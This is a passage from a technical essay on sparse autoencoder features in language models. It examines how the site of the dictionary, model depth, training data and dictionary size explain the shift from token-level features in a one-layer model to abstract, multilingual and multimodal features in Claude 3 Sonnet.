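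By itself, the change of site should have favoured token features in Sonnet, the opposite of the shift Anthropic reported. But the residual stream also collects any abstract results from earlier layers, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Features in the residual stream persist from layer to layer. Cho and colleagues found that single-token features kept their directions more consistently than other features between the first two layers of GPT-2 Small. Single-token features also point closer to their top token's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features. This alignment weakens with depth, which suggests that the embedding's influence fades. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single dictionary trained on every layer of the stream at once. In larger models, neighbouring layers were more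 alike and features tended to be active at more layers.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tried to trace where features in the residual stream come from. For each feature in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, they looked for a feature with a similar direction in the previous layer's stream, in the MLP output and in the attention output, then checked which of these matches were active at the same time as the feature. From about layer 16 of 26, more features appeared to come from the previous layer's stream, and after layer 18 fewer appeared to come from the MLP block. Many features found in late layers are therefore probably inherited from earlier ones.

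However, similar directions are imperfect evidence of origin. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) questions matching features this way and tests links by intervention instead. It removes one MLP feature's contribution at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, rebuilds the stream and measures which stream features change.

Public dictionaries now allow a direct comparison of the two sites. Gemma Scope covers the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of the same size at each site. Llama Scope does the same for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

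Gemma Scope compares the three sites by how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations, which does not show which site has more abstract features. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Predictions consistently worsened more for the residual stream than for the other two sites, although the dictionaries missed a similar share of the variance at all three. The researchers suggest that even small errors in the residual stream can matter because all earlier layers communicate with later ones through it, whereas one block's output is usually a small part of the total.

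These suites also differ slightly from Anthropic's 2023 study in where they read the MLP block. They read its output, after the second matrix, while Bricken and colleagues read the neuron activations before that matrix. This choice can affect how many components an explanation needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares the two sites as starting points for explaining how Gemma-2-2B produces particular outputs. At similar accuracy, explanations built from neuron activations needed about a hundredth as many components as those built from MLP outputs.

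Dead features can also distort a comparison between sites. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports "mixed success" with MLP dictionaries because, outside the early layers, many of their features never fired. In some cases, fewer than half of the features in a dictionary were active enough for automated interpretability. If one kind of feature is more likely to die than another, the surviving features would misrepresent what the site contains.

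To test the effect of the site directly, researchers could train dictionaries of equal size on the neuron activations and the residual stream at the same layer, with similar sparsity and few dead features. They could then sort a random sample of features from each dictionary by kind. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

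## The effect of the model's depth, size and training data

Training a dictionary on another layer or site can reveal different computations, but only ones the model already performs. Some of Sonnet's abstract features may depend on steps that a one-layer model is too shallow to perform. If so, no dictionary trained on a one-layer model could contain those features, whatever the dictionary's size or training objective.

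### What a single attention layer can gather

In a one-layer model, attention reads only embeddings, because no earlier block has added anything to the streams. Write $\mathbf{e}_t$ for the embedding of the token at position *t*, including any information about its position. Leaving out normalization, the MLP block at position *T* receives

$$\mathbf{s}_T = \mathbf{e}_T + \sum_{h}\frac{\sum_{t\le T} w_h(\mathbf{e}_T,\mathbf{e}_t)\,V_h\mathbf{e}_t}{\sum_{t\le T} w_h(\mathbf{e}_T,\mathbf{e}_t)}$$

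Attention head *h* gives each token a positive weight $w_h$, and its matrix $V_h$ determines what it copies from that token. Every term in these sums depends on the current token and at most one other, so none depends on how two earlier tokens relate.

Some features require two successive rounds of attention. Whether they should fire at one position depends on a property of another position, and the model must first compute that property from still other tokens. A one-layer model cannot, in general, form such features because it has only one round of attention. Its MLP block can combine what attention has gathered, but it runs after attention and processes each position separately, so the model cannot use the result to retrieve information from other positions.

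Sonnet's feature for functions that add is an example, since it also fires on a function that calls another function to do the adding. Take this program:

```
def foo(a, b): return a + b
def baz(a, b): return a * b
def bar(a, b): return foo(a, b)
bar(3, 4)
```

The feature should fire on the last "bar", because bar calls foo and foo adds. If "+" and "*" are swapped, foo multiplies and the feature should not fire. Both programs contain the same tokens, so without information about position, the sums above would be identical for both, and so would the MLP activations and the activations of every feature in any dictionary trained on them.

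Information about position distinguishes the cases, because "+" is now in a different place. But its position matters only because of the definition it is in, and definitions can start anywhere. A one-layer model could memorise a few fixed layouts, but not every possible one.

Three layers are enough in principle. In the first, attention could copy each function's name onto the tokens of its body, so that "+" is labelled "inside foo" and the call to foo is labelled "inside bar". In the second, attention at that call could find the tokens labelled "inside foo" and pick up the fact that foo adds. In the third, attention at the last "bar" could find the tokens labelled "inside bar" and pick up the result. Sonnet may do this differently, but it needs some way to pass an intermediate result from one position to another.

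### How strict the limit is

Theorists have proved versions of this limit for simplified tasks. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, studied the problem of finding the last earlier occurrence of the current token and reporting the token that followed it. For a text of *n* tokens, a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, *m* dimensions and *p* bits of precision can solve it only if

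$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant *c*. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of *n*.

The proof uses a text in which markers alternate with bits. Exactly one marker matches the final token, and the answer is the bit after that marker. A single attention layer treats each token separately, so it sums the bits' contributions in the same way whichever marker matches. These sums hold roughly *hmp* bits of information. They must yield the right answer for any choice of marker, so they must preserve all roughly *n*/2 bits in the text.

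The theorem holds for any function applied after attention, so neither a larger MLP block nor a larger dictionary would help. But it rules out very little for short texts. Anthropic's one-layer model has a stream of 128 dimensions, which gives a product of 2,048 even at 16 bits of precision, enough to satisfy the bound for any text shorter than about 4,000 tokens. The obstacle in practice may be learning, since Sanford and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on this task, while two-layer ones learned it.

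*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) describes a task closer to the code example. The text lists the values of two functions, *g* and *h*, and the model has to find *h*(*g*(*x*)). In the program above, *g* would give the function that bar calls, and *h* would give what that function does. No one-layer transformer with standard attention can solve the task if the transformer's size grows more slowly than every positive power of the lists' length. Extra layers remove this difficulty. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives a construction that composes *L* steps using *L* + 1 layers with one head each, where each layer looks up the next result.

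The limit on one layer is nevertheless a matter of cost. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, worked out the exact cost of one task for a layer that has attention but no MLP block. In the smallest case, the layer must report whether exactly one of two bits is 1. With a single head, the answer depends on the sign of a numerator *s* that adds up a constant, a term for the first bit and a term for the second. For any sum of that form,

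$$s(0,0) - s(0,1) - s(1,0) + s(1,1) = 0$$

so *s* cannot be positive whenever the bits agree and negative whenever they differ. Two heads are enough. In general, *k* heads can tell whether the number of ones among *k* bits is odd, but they fail for *k* + 1 bits, even with unlimited width and precision. With $2^n$ heads, on the other hand, one layer can compute any function of *n* bits. These exact counts do not carry over to the 2023 model, whose MLP block could compare two bits as easily as it combines "the" with a mathematical context.

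### What needs no composition

A model can compute a topic feature without an intermediate result. In a text about Australia, words such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" are each evidence of the topic on their own. One round of attention can add up this evidence, and the MLP block can apply a threshold. This is probably why even the one-layer dictionaries had features for Australia and Canada.

A model needs little depth to link a few translations of "bridge". To recognise the Golden Gate Bridge by name, it has to join two or three neighbouring words, and even to recognise a description that never names the bridge, it may only have to add up clues. The argument from depth is therefore strong for Sonnet's code features but weak for the multilingual features that made the study famous.

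A model can also reach the right answer without representing the intermediate step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A one-layer model might also answer "Austin" if its MLP block had memorised the combination of "Dallas" and "capital". It would then have a feature tied to those two words and would not need one for Texas, so correct answers from a shallow model are poor evidence that it has the same features as a deep one.

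### Larger models share more features between languages

Researchers have not measured how features that require composition across layers vary with model size. They have mostly measured how much languages share features. One layer could in principle support this sharing, so if it increases with model size, the increase is not necessarily due to depth.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Lindsey and colleagues measured how much a model's features overlap between languages. They collected paragraphs on a range of topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. For each layer and each pair of languages, they computed the Jaccard index of the two versions' features, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model,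 had more overlap than a smaller one. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku.

The improvement was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs. The languages in each pair use different scripts, so shared spelling cannot explain it. But each model had its own dictionary, and one may produce more spurious activations than another, which would affect the overlap in long texts. The comparison also does not separate the effect of depth from the effects of width and training data.

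*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of public dictionaries from Alibaba's Qwen Team, allows a similar comparison for features related to toxic language. Using text in 13 languages, the researchers selected the ten features in each language and layer whose firing rates differed most between toxic and clean examples. They then measured how much these selections overlapped between languages. In both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, the overlap peaked in the middle layers, and it was somewhat stronger and more stable in the larger model. It was also higher between European languages than between distant ones.

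The team then used the English selection to detect toxic text in the other languages. This worked better in the larger model, but detection remained much harder for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic than for Russian or French. Many of the shared features therefore probably capture something broader than English swear words but still depend on language.

In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of differing dictionaries by comparing individual neurons. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through five models from the multilingual BLOOM family, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Their score is the average similarity of activations between translations of a verse, minus the average similarity between different verses in different languages. The score rose with model size, and they report similar results for Llama 2 models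 of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Single-token features also become rarer in larger models, although in that comparison the dictionaries differ as well as the models.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, found that feature sharing did not increase with model size. They trained dictionaries on five models solving school mathematics problems in six languages. Depending on the layer, 11% to 62% of active features were shared between languages in Qwen3-1.7B, and 13% to 51% in Qwen3-4B. Model families differed far more, with 87% to 96% shared in Gemma-3-4B and only 4% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B. At least among models this small, size alone does not determine the proportion of shared features.

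### Depth on its own

None of these comparisons changes depth while keeping width and training data fixed:

| Study | Models | Layers | Width of stream | Training data | Larger or deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | 28 and 36 | 2,048 and 4,096 | Same family | Somewhat more sharing |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | 28 and 36 | 2,048 and 2,560 | Same family | About the same |
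| Zeng and colleagues | BLOOM, 560M to 7.1B | 24 to 30 | 1,024 to 4,096 | Same family | More alignment by meaning |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Two small multilingual designs | 4 and 12 | 768 for both, as reported | Stories; web text | A peak in the middle layers |

The BLOOM models in the comparison differ mostly in width. The three smallest have 24 layers and the two largest have 30, while the residual stream is four times as wide in the largest model as in the smallest.

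Harrasse and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of depth. The multilingual score peaks in the middle layers of their 12-layer models, which have 177.6 million parameters, but is about equal in every layer of their 4-layer models, which have 68.5 million. They take this as a sign that a model needs some minimum size before it develops a shared space in its middle layers. But the training data also differed. The 12-layer models trained on web text, and the 4-layer models trained on translations of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that may need fewer abstractions.

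The reported widths are also doubtful. With a vocabulary of 119,547 items and a width of 768, the embeddings alone would have about 92 million parameters, more than the 4-layer model's reported total. That model was probably narrower, in which case depth, width and data all changed together here too.

A flat score means only that multilingual features are not concentrated in particular layers of the 4-layer models, which may still have such features. Smith's results for the six-layer Pythia-70M showed that having several layers does not guarantee abstract features.

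### Training data as a rival explanation

A model can learn to connect only the forms of a concept that it receives. Images are the clearest example. Anthropic's one-layer model accepts only text tokens, and adding layers would not have let it process images, so the image results for Sonnet are not evidence about the effect of depth.

For code, training data is a less likely explanation. The Pile contains a lot of code, and the 2023 dictionaries had features for several kinds of it. Bricken and colleagues did not test whether their one-layer model had a feature for functions that call an adding function, but if it lacked one, a shortage of examples would not explain why.

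Harrasse and colleagues trained identical 12-layer models on mixtures with 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The middle-layer peak in shared features appeared in all of them, and also in a version trained without English. In these models, shared features therefore didn't depend on having a dominant language, and having one didn't prevent them.

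However, even the 90% mixture had 2.5% Arabic, about 19 times the share of Arabic script in the one-layer model's training data. The 12-layer model did train on fewer Arabic tokens, about 89 million out of 3.55 billion, compared with about 130 million out of 100 billion for the one-layer model. But the one-layer model's tokenizer often needed two tokens for a single Arabic character, whereas Harrasse and colleagues' tokenizer needed about two for a whole word. The one-layer model was therefore probably trained on less Arabic text, split into pieces that were harder to connect with a meaning.

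In one of their examples, the mix of training languages made a difference at fixed depth and width. They asked each model for the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic prompt did not activate a group of features for men and women that the prompt activated in most other languages. The Arabic prompt did activate the group once the share of English fell to 50%. When the researchers artificially activated the missing group in the 90% model, it answered correctly in Arabic. This is a single prompt, and the researchers grouped the features by hand, but it is the most direct evidence here that training data can determine whether a model uses a shared concept in a given language.

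Their most striking figures are less reliable. They report that the features specific to each non-English language overlap with English-specific features by about 77% in the 20% mixture and 84% in the 90% mixture, and that the features specific to different non-English languages overlap with one another by about 89%. By their definition, a feature is specific to a language only if at least half of the passages on which it fires are in that language. A feature can therefore be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its passages are in each. The overlap should be close to zero under this definition, so the reported percentages must come from some other calculation.

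*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact model designed from the start for 70 languages, with 3.35 billion parameters and 36 layers. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on layer 28. It reports that about 76% of the features were universal, meaning that they fired broadly across scripts, while another 6% were specific to one script and 1.4% to one language.

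"Universal" is a weaker property than "abstract", because a feature for digits or full stops would also be universal. One universal feature, however, fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts, which is closer to a shared meaning. The percentages also depend on thresholds that the researchers did not vary, and on a dictionary with about 140 features active per token, although training aimed for 64. The count covers one layer and one training run. Without the same count for a mainly English model of similar size, we cannot tell how much of the sharing comes from the training data.

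The same researchers compared four regional versions of Tiny Aya, which share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. The universal share was between 76% and 79% in all four. Changing the data at the end of training seems to have little effect on the overall proportions, though the features themselves could still differ between versions.

The amount of training also matters. Zeng and colleagues found that alignment by meaning increased across successive checkpoints of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, whose depth and width stayed the same. But a lack of training probably does not explain the one-layer model's results, because that model was trained on 28 times as many tokens as the 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues.

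The language studies suggest that a model can use some of the same features for several languages even when one of them makes up only a modest part of its training data. The grammar features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, also support this. More data in a language may make shared features fire more reliably, since Karne found that features missed the same content more often in Serbian than in English.

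### Whether shared features are interchangeable

Most of these studies count a feature as shared if it fires in two languages, which doesn't show whether it has the same function in both. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the features for antonyms and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the language of the question. They set the inserted features to six times their normal strength, and the switch began to work at about four times in each language. The result is therefore better evidence that the features have the same function across languages than of how the model behaves without intervention.

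Bogdanov and Huang tested interchangeability more systematically. They took the activation vectors **x** and **y** from solutions to the same mathematics problem in two languages, and found the set *S* of features active in both. They then gave those features in **x** the strengths they had in **y**:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in S}\big(f_i(\mathbf{y}) - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

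If the features are interchangeable, swapping them should hardly change the model's next prediction. The researchers measured the change in the predicted probabilities as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, subtracted the change caused by swaps within one language, and divided the result by the number of features swapped.

In Qwen3-1.7B, features became more interchangeable as more of them were shared. Between layers 16 and 26, the shared proportion of active features rose from 11.5% to 62.4%, while the disruption per feature fell from 0.042 to 0.0085. At layer 26, the swap still changed the model's most likely next token in 36% of cases, partly because it involved many more features.

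In Gemma-3-4B, about 90% of active features were shared between languages, even when the two texts solved different problems. A high rate of sharing is therefore weak evidence that the shared features represent the content of a particular problem. Swapping the shared features changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

The researchers also trained a second set of dictionaries with an added incentive to use similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the features' activations more similar across languages at nearly every layer of every model. The disruption per feature fell at all 25 Qwen layers tested, but at none of the 16 Gemma layers and only 14 of the 37 layers in Llama and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model. Features with similar activations therefore do not necessarily have similar functions.

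*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) draws the same distinction between recurring features and causal ones for translation. It looks for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, using four combinations of prompt, source and target language. Each combination yielded 42 to 206 candidates, but only 22 in each model recurred in all four.

Even where sharing is real, it may have little to do with concepts. Among the most consistently shared features, Bogdanov and Huang found some for the punctuation that ends a sentence before an answer, the verb that introduces the answer and the start of a reasoning step. The verb features respond to the same function across different wordings, so they count as abstract, but they track the layout of a solution rather than its mathematics.

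## The effect of dictionary size

Enlarging a dictionary splits broad features into narrower ones and adds features for concepts that the smaller dictionary left out. In the one-layer model, splitting produced more features tied to particular tokens in particular contexts. Adding features for new concepts helps explain why Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had features for so many individual people and places, but it does less to explain why those features were abstract.

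### Splitting in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same model to see how features change as the dictionary grows. In A/0, which has 512 features, a single feature fires on every token of base64 strings. In A/1, which has 4,096, three features together cover these tokens. One fires more on letters and another more on digits. Base64 can encode any kind of data, and the third feature fires on strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers worked this out after noticing that it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. A/2, which has 16,384 features, has many more base64 features. Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" for this division of one feature into several.

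The split between letters and digits helps with prediction, although it looks arbitrary. The tokenizer would normally merge two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The digit feature accordingly gives digits much lower logits than the letter feature does.

Splitting also explains why several features in the smallest dictionaries fire strongly on every instance of one token, such as the " P" that begins a word like " Pattern". A model has no obvious reason to use MLP neurons for such a feature, because it can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without them. The researchers think the model has many " P" features, each with a different context and effect on the next token, and that a small dictionary merges them. In larger dictionaries, they found narrower " P" features that fire in different contexts.

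In larger dictionaries, the features for mathematical prose activate in narrower contexts and promote narrower sets of tokens. In A/0, the feature for "the" in mathematics promotes general terms such as "remainder" and "theorem". In A/2, the feature for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Some features merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they do not form a neat tree.

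As the dictionaries grew, features for a token or a context alone tended to split into token-in-context features. The hundred or more features for "the" in A/4 fit this pattern. If Sonnet's dictionaries had differed from the earlier ones only in being larger, we would expect them to contain more token-in-context features, so splitting cannot explain why abstract features appeared.

### Narrower features can still be abstract

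Splitting also occurred in Sonnet. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. The narrower features point in similar directions to the original feature and have related meanings.

A narrow feature can still be invariant to surface form. The Golden Gate Bridge feature covers a much narrower subject than a feature for San Francisco, yet it fires on text in several languages and on photographs. This invariance is lost when a feature splits by word or language, but not when it splits by subject. The splits that Bricken and colleagues describe in the one-layer model mostly followed tokens and kinds of text. Templeton and colleagues did not measure how often Sonnet's features split in each way, so the net effect of dictionary size on abstractness in Sonnet is unknown.

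### Rarer concepts

Sonnet's larger dictionaries also have features with no counterpart in the smallest. For example, the middle and largest dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, but the smallest has nothing related nearby.

To study coverage more systematically, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet short prompts that each named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five features most active on the last token and had Sonnet describe what each fires on. A human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

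How often a concept occurs in the training text largely determines whether it has a feature. Chemical elements that the text mentions often almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The researchers checked this for four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. Let $p_{50}$ be the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having its own feature. In all three dictionaries, it was slightly below one over the number of alive features:

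$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and one feature is enough to reconstruct it. A dictionary of *N* features then achieves the lowest loss by covering the *N* most common concepts. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, the *n*-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*, so the rarest concept covered has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about a link to Zipf's law.

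We can use the rule to estimate how rare a concept each dictionary could cover. These figures use 1/*N* itself, so the true thresholds should be slightly rarer:

| Dictionary | Alive or usable features | Even chance of a feature at about |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, A/1 | 3,636 | 1 in 3,600 tokens (extrapolated) |
| Sonnet, smallest | 1.03 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| Sonnet, middle | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
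| Sonnet, largest | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this estimate, Sonnet's smallest dictionary covers concepts about 280 times rarer than those A/1 covers. Someone whose name appears once in 100,000 tokens would probably have a feature in Sonnet's dictionary but not in A/1, even if both models represented that person equally well.

The figure for A/1 is an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues derived the rule from three dictionaries at one layer of one model, and tested it only on concepts that a single word can name. Two features of A/1 are at least compatible with the rule. Arabic script makes up about 1 in 770 tokens, well above the threshold. The feature for the journal abbreviation "pone" fires on about 1 in 5,000 tokens, slightly below the threshold. But the researchers chose which features to discuss, so these two are not a fair test of the rule.

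The rule may also fail in larger dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues point out that some concepts vary continuously, like a position on a circle. A dictionary can keep lowering its loss on such a concept by dividing the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, each with its own feature. In one simulation, a single common concept like this took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million concepts. They could not determine whether this happens in real models. When they also varied the distance from the centre of the circle, the dictionary gained little from adding more arcs.

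A small dictionary can represent a rare concept as a combination of broader features, even if it has no feature devoted to that concept. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for a single New York City feature would find nothing in such a dictionary.

### What Sonnet's smallest dictionary already had

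Sonnet's abstract and multimodal features did not depend on a dictionary of 34 million features, or even 4 million. The smallest dictionary contains the features for errors in code and for functions that add, as well as one for inner conflict. It also contains features for tourist attractions and for transit infrastructure, both of which also fire on relevant images. The transit feature covers trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes.

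The larger dictionaries added features for more specific subjects. Templeton and colleagues show features for Richard Feynman and Margaret Thatcher from the middle dictionary and one for the Golden Gate Bridge from the largest. In the smallest dictionary, the bridge activates a feature for tourist attractions that the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel also activate. Dictionary size probably explains why the study's most famous feature is about one particular bridge, but not why it responds to both text and pictures.

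The remaining difference is in dictionary size, between 4,096 features and about a million. The obvious test would be a dictionary of a few thousand features for Sonnet, but Anthropic's study doesn't include one. Results from other models suggest that a dictionary need not be large to contain broad features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In one with only 300 features, a feature fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue", so it follows a shared meaning across different words, at least in English. English and Russian also shared many features in Karne's dictionaries for Gemma-3-27B, which had 16,384 features per layer.

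### Absolute and relative size

These comparisons have so far used the number of features in a dictionary, but the gap between the two studies may be much smaller relative to the width of the activations. A/5 has 256 features per neuron. If Sonnet's residual stream had 8,192 dimensions, as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models do, its smallest dictionary would have 128 features per dimension, half the ratio of A/5 despite having eight times as many features. The largest would have 4,096 per dimension, or about 1,400 counting only alive features.

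The coverage rule uses the absolute number of alive features, so it gives the same threshold for two dictionaries trained on the same kind of text, even if their activations differ in width. Width still affects how many directions a model can keep apart, so a dictionary for a very narrow layer may run out of distinct features to find.

Dictionary size relative to the number of features in the model may matter more than dictionary size relative to the model's width. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines dictionaries that are too small for the features they have to represent. In a toy example with two correlated features, a dictionary with only one feature mixes them, while a dictionary with two recovers both perfectly. Nobody knows how many features Anthropic's one-layer, 512-neuron model or Sonnet has, but Sonnet presumably has far more. Sonnet's 34-million-feature dictionary lacks features for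 some London boroughs, which suggests that even it was too small to give every concept its own feature.

### New features or new combinations

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied what the additional features in a larger dictionary represent. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and developed stitching, a method that inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there and should replace the old version.

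Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they used feature directions as a guide. They called a feature new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. Between dictionaries of equal size, only 6% of features lacked a match, so differences between training runs explain little of the 43%. Bussmann and colleagues later summarised the finding as about one-third of features being new when a dictionary doubles in size.

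One new feature fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. For the larger dictionary, the corresponding errors are 2.52 and 2.23. The smaller dictionary therefore misses information about the phrase rather than just describing it more broadly.

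Many of the other features resemble ones in the smaller dictionary, and some resemble several at once. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain how such combinations can arise. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, which the sparsity penalty favours because only one feature is then active at a time.

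The researchers trained a second, smaller dictionary on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary to break these combinations into parts. The second dictionary has 2,304 features and uses about four of them to describe each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E, so a feature for a person can also carry information about spelling. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete.

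"The" in mathematical prose combines a token with a context, just as a blue square combines a colour with a shape. These results therefore make it more plausible that some token-in-context features in the one-layer model are combinations formed by the dictionary, a possibility that Bricken and colleagues had raised. But Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream of a different model, GPT-2 Small, so they did not test the one-layer features directly.

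### Absorption

Splitting can also leave a broad feature in place but stop it from firing on some of the tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the information that the word begins with S. The paper calls this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one.

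Ablations in a spelling task indicated that the model was using the absorbed information. Ablating the feature for "short" greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but it had little effect once the part of the feature's direction that represents "begins with S" had been removed.

The sparsity penalty explains why absorption pays. Let **p** be the direction for "begins with S" and **c** the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is **p** + **c**. Two separate features reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature along the combined direction does it with less:

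$$\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The total strength falls from 2 to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. The dictionary already needed a feature for "short", so this reduction requires no extra features. The broad feature can still activate on other words that begin with S.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general explanation, showing that dictionary learning keeps two features stable when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the other can take. A narrow feature inside a broad one breaks this condition, because the narrow one cannot be on when the broad one is off.

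Among Gemma Scope dictionaries, absorption was more common in those with about 65,000 features than in those with about 16,000, and more common in those with fewer active features per token. It also appeared in every other dictionary tested, including ones for Llama and Qwen models. These measurements probably underestimate absorption, because they count only cases where the broad feature is completely inactive and one other feature is clearly active in its place.

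Absorption can affect features for meanings as well as features for surface properties such as first letters. In the model of children's stories, the 300-feature dictionary has a feature for female words that fires on "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in the 1,000-feature dictionary misses both names because each has its own feature. A larger dictionary can therefore make an abstract feature less reliable even if the model still represents the abstraction. Absorption could also produce misses like those Karne found on Serbian text, if a feature for a particular language fired in place of a shared one.

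### Dictionaries with several levels

Bussmann and colleagues designed a training method to keep broad features intact as dictionaries grow. They call the result a Matryoshka dictionary, after the nested Russian dolls. It consists of several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* features, training minimises

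$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

plus a term that discourages dead features. A separate rule limits how many features can be active. The first group has to reconstruct the activations without help from later groups, so it has to cover broad concepts. If its feature for female words missed "Lily", the error in the smallest reconstruction would grow, even if a later feature covered the name.

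The researchers trained a Matryoshka dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared it with an ordinary dictionary at an average of 40 active features per token:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

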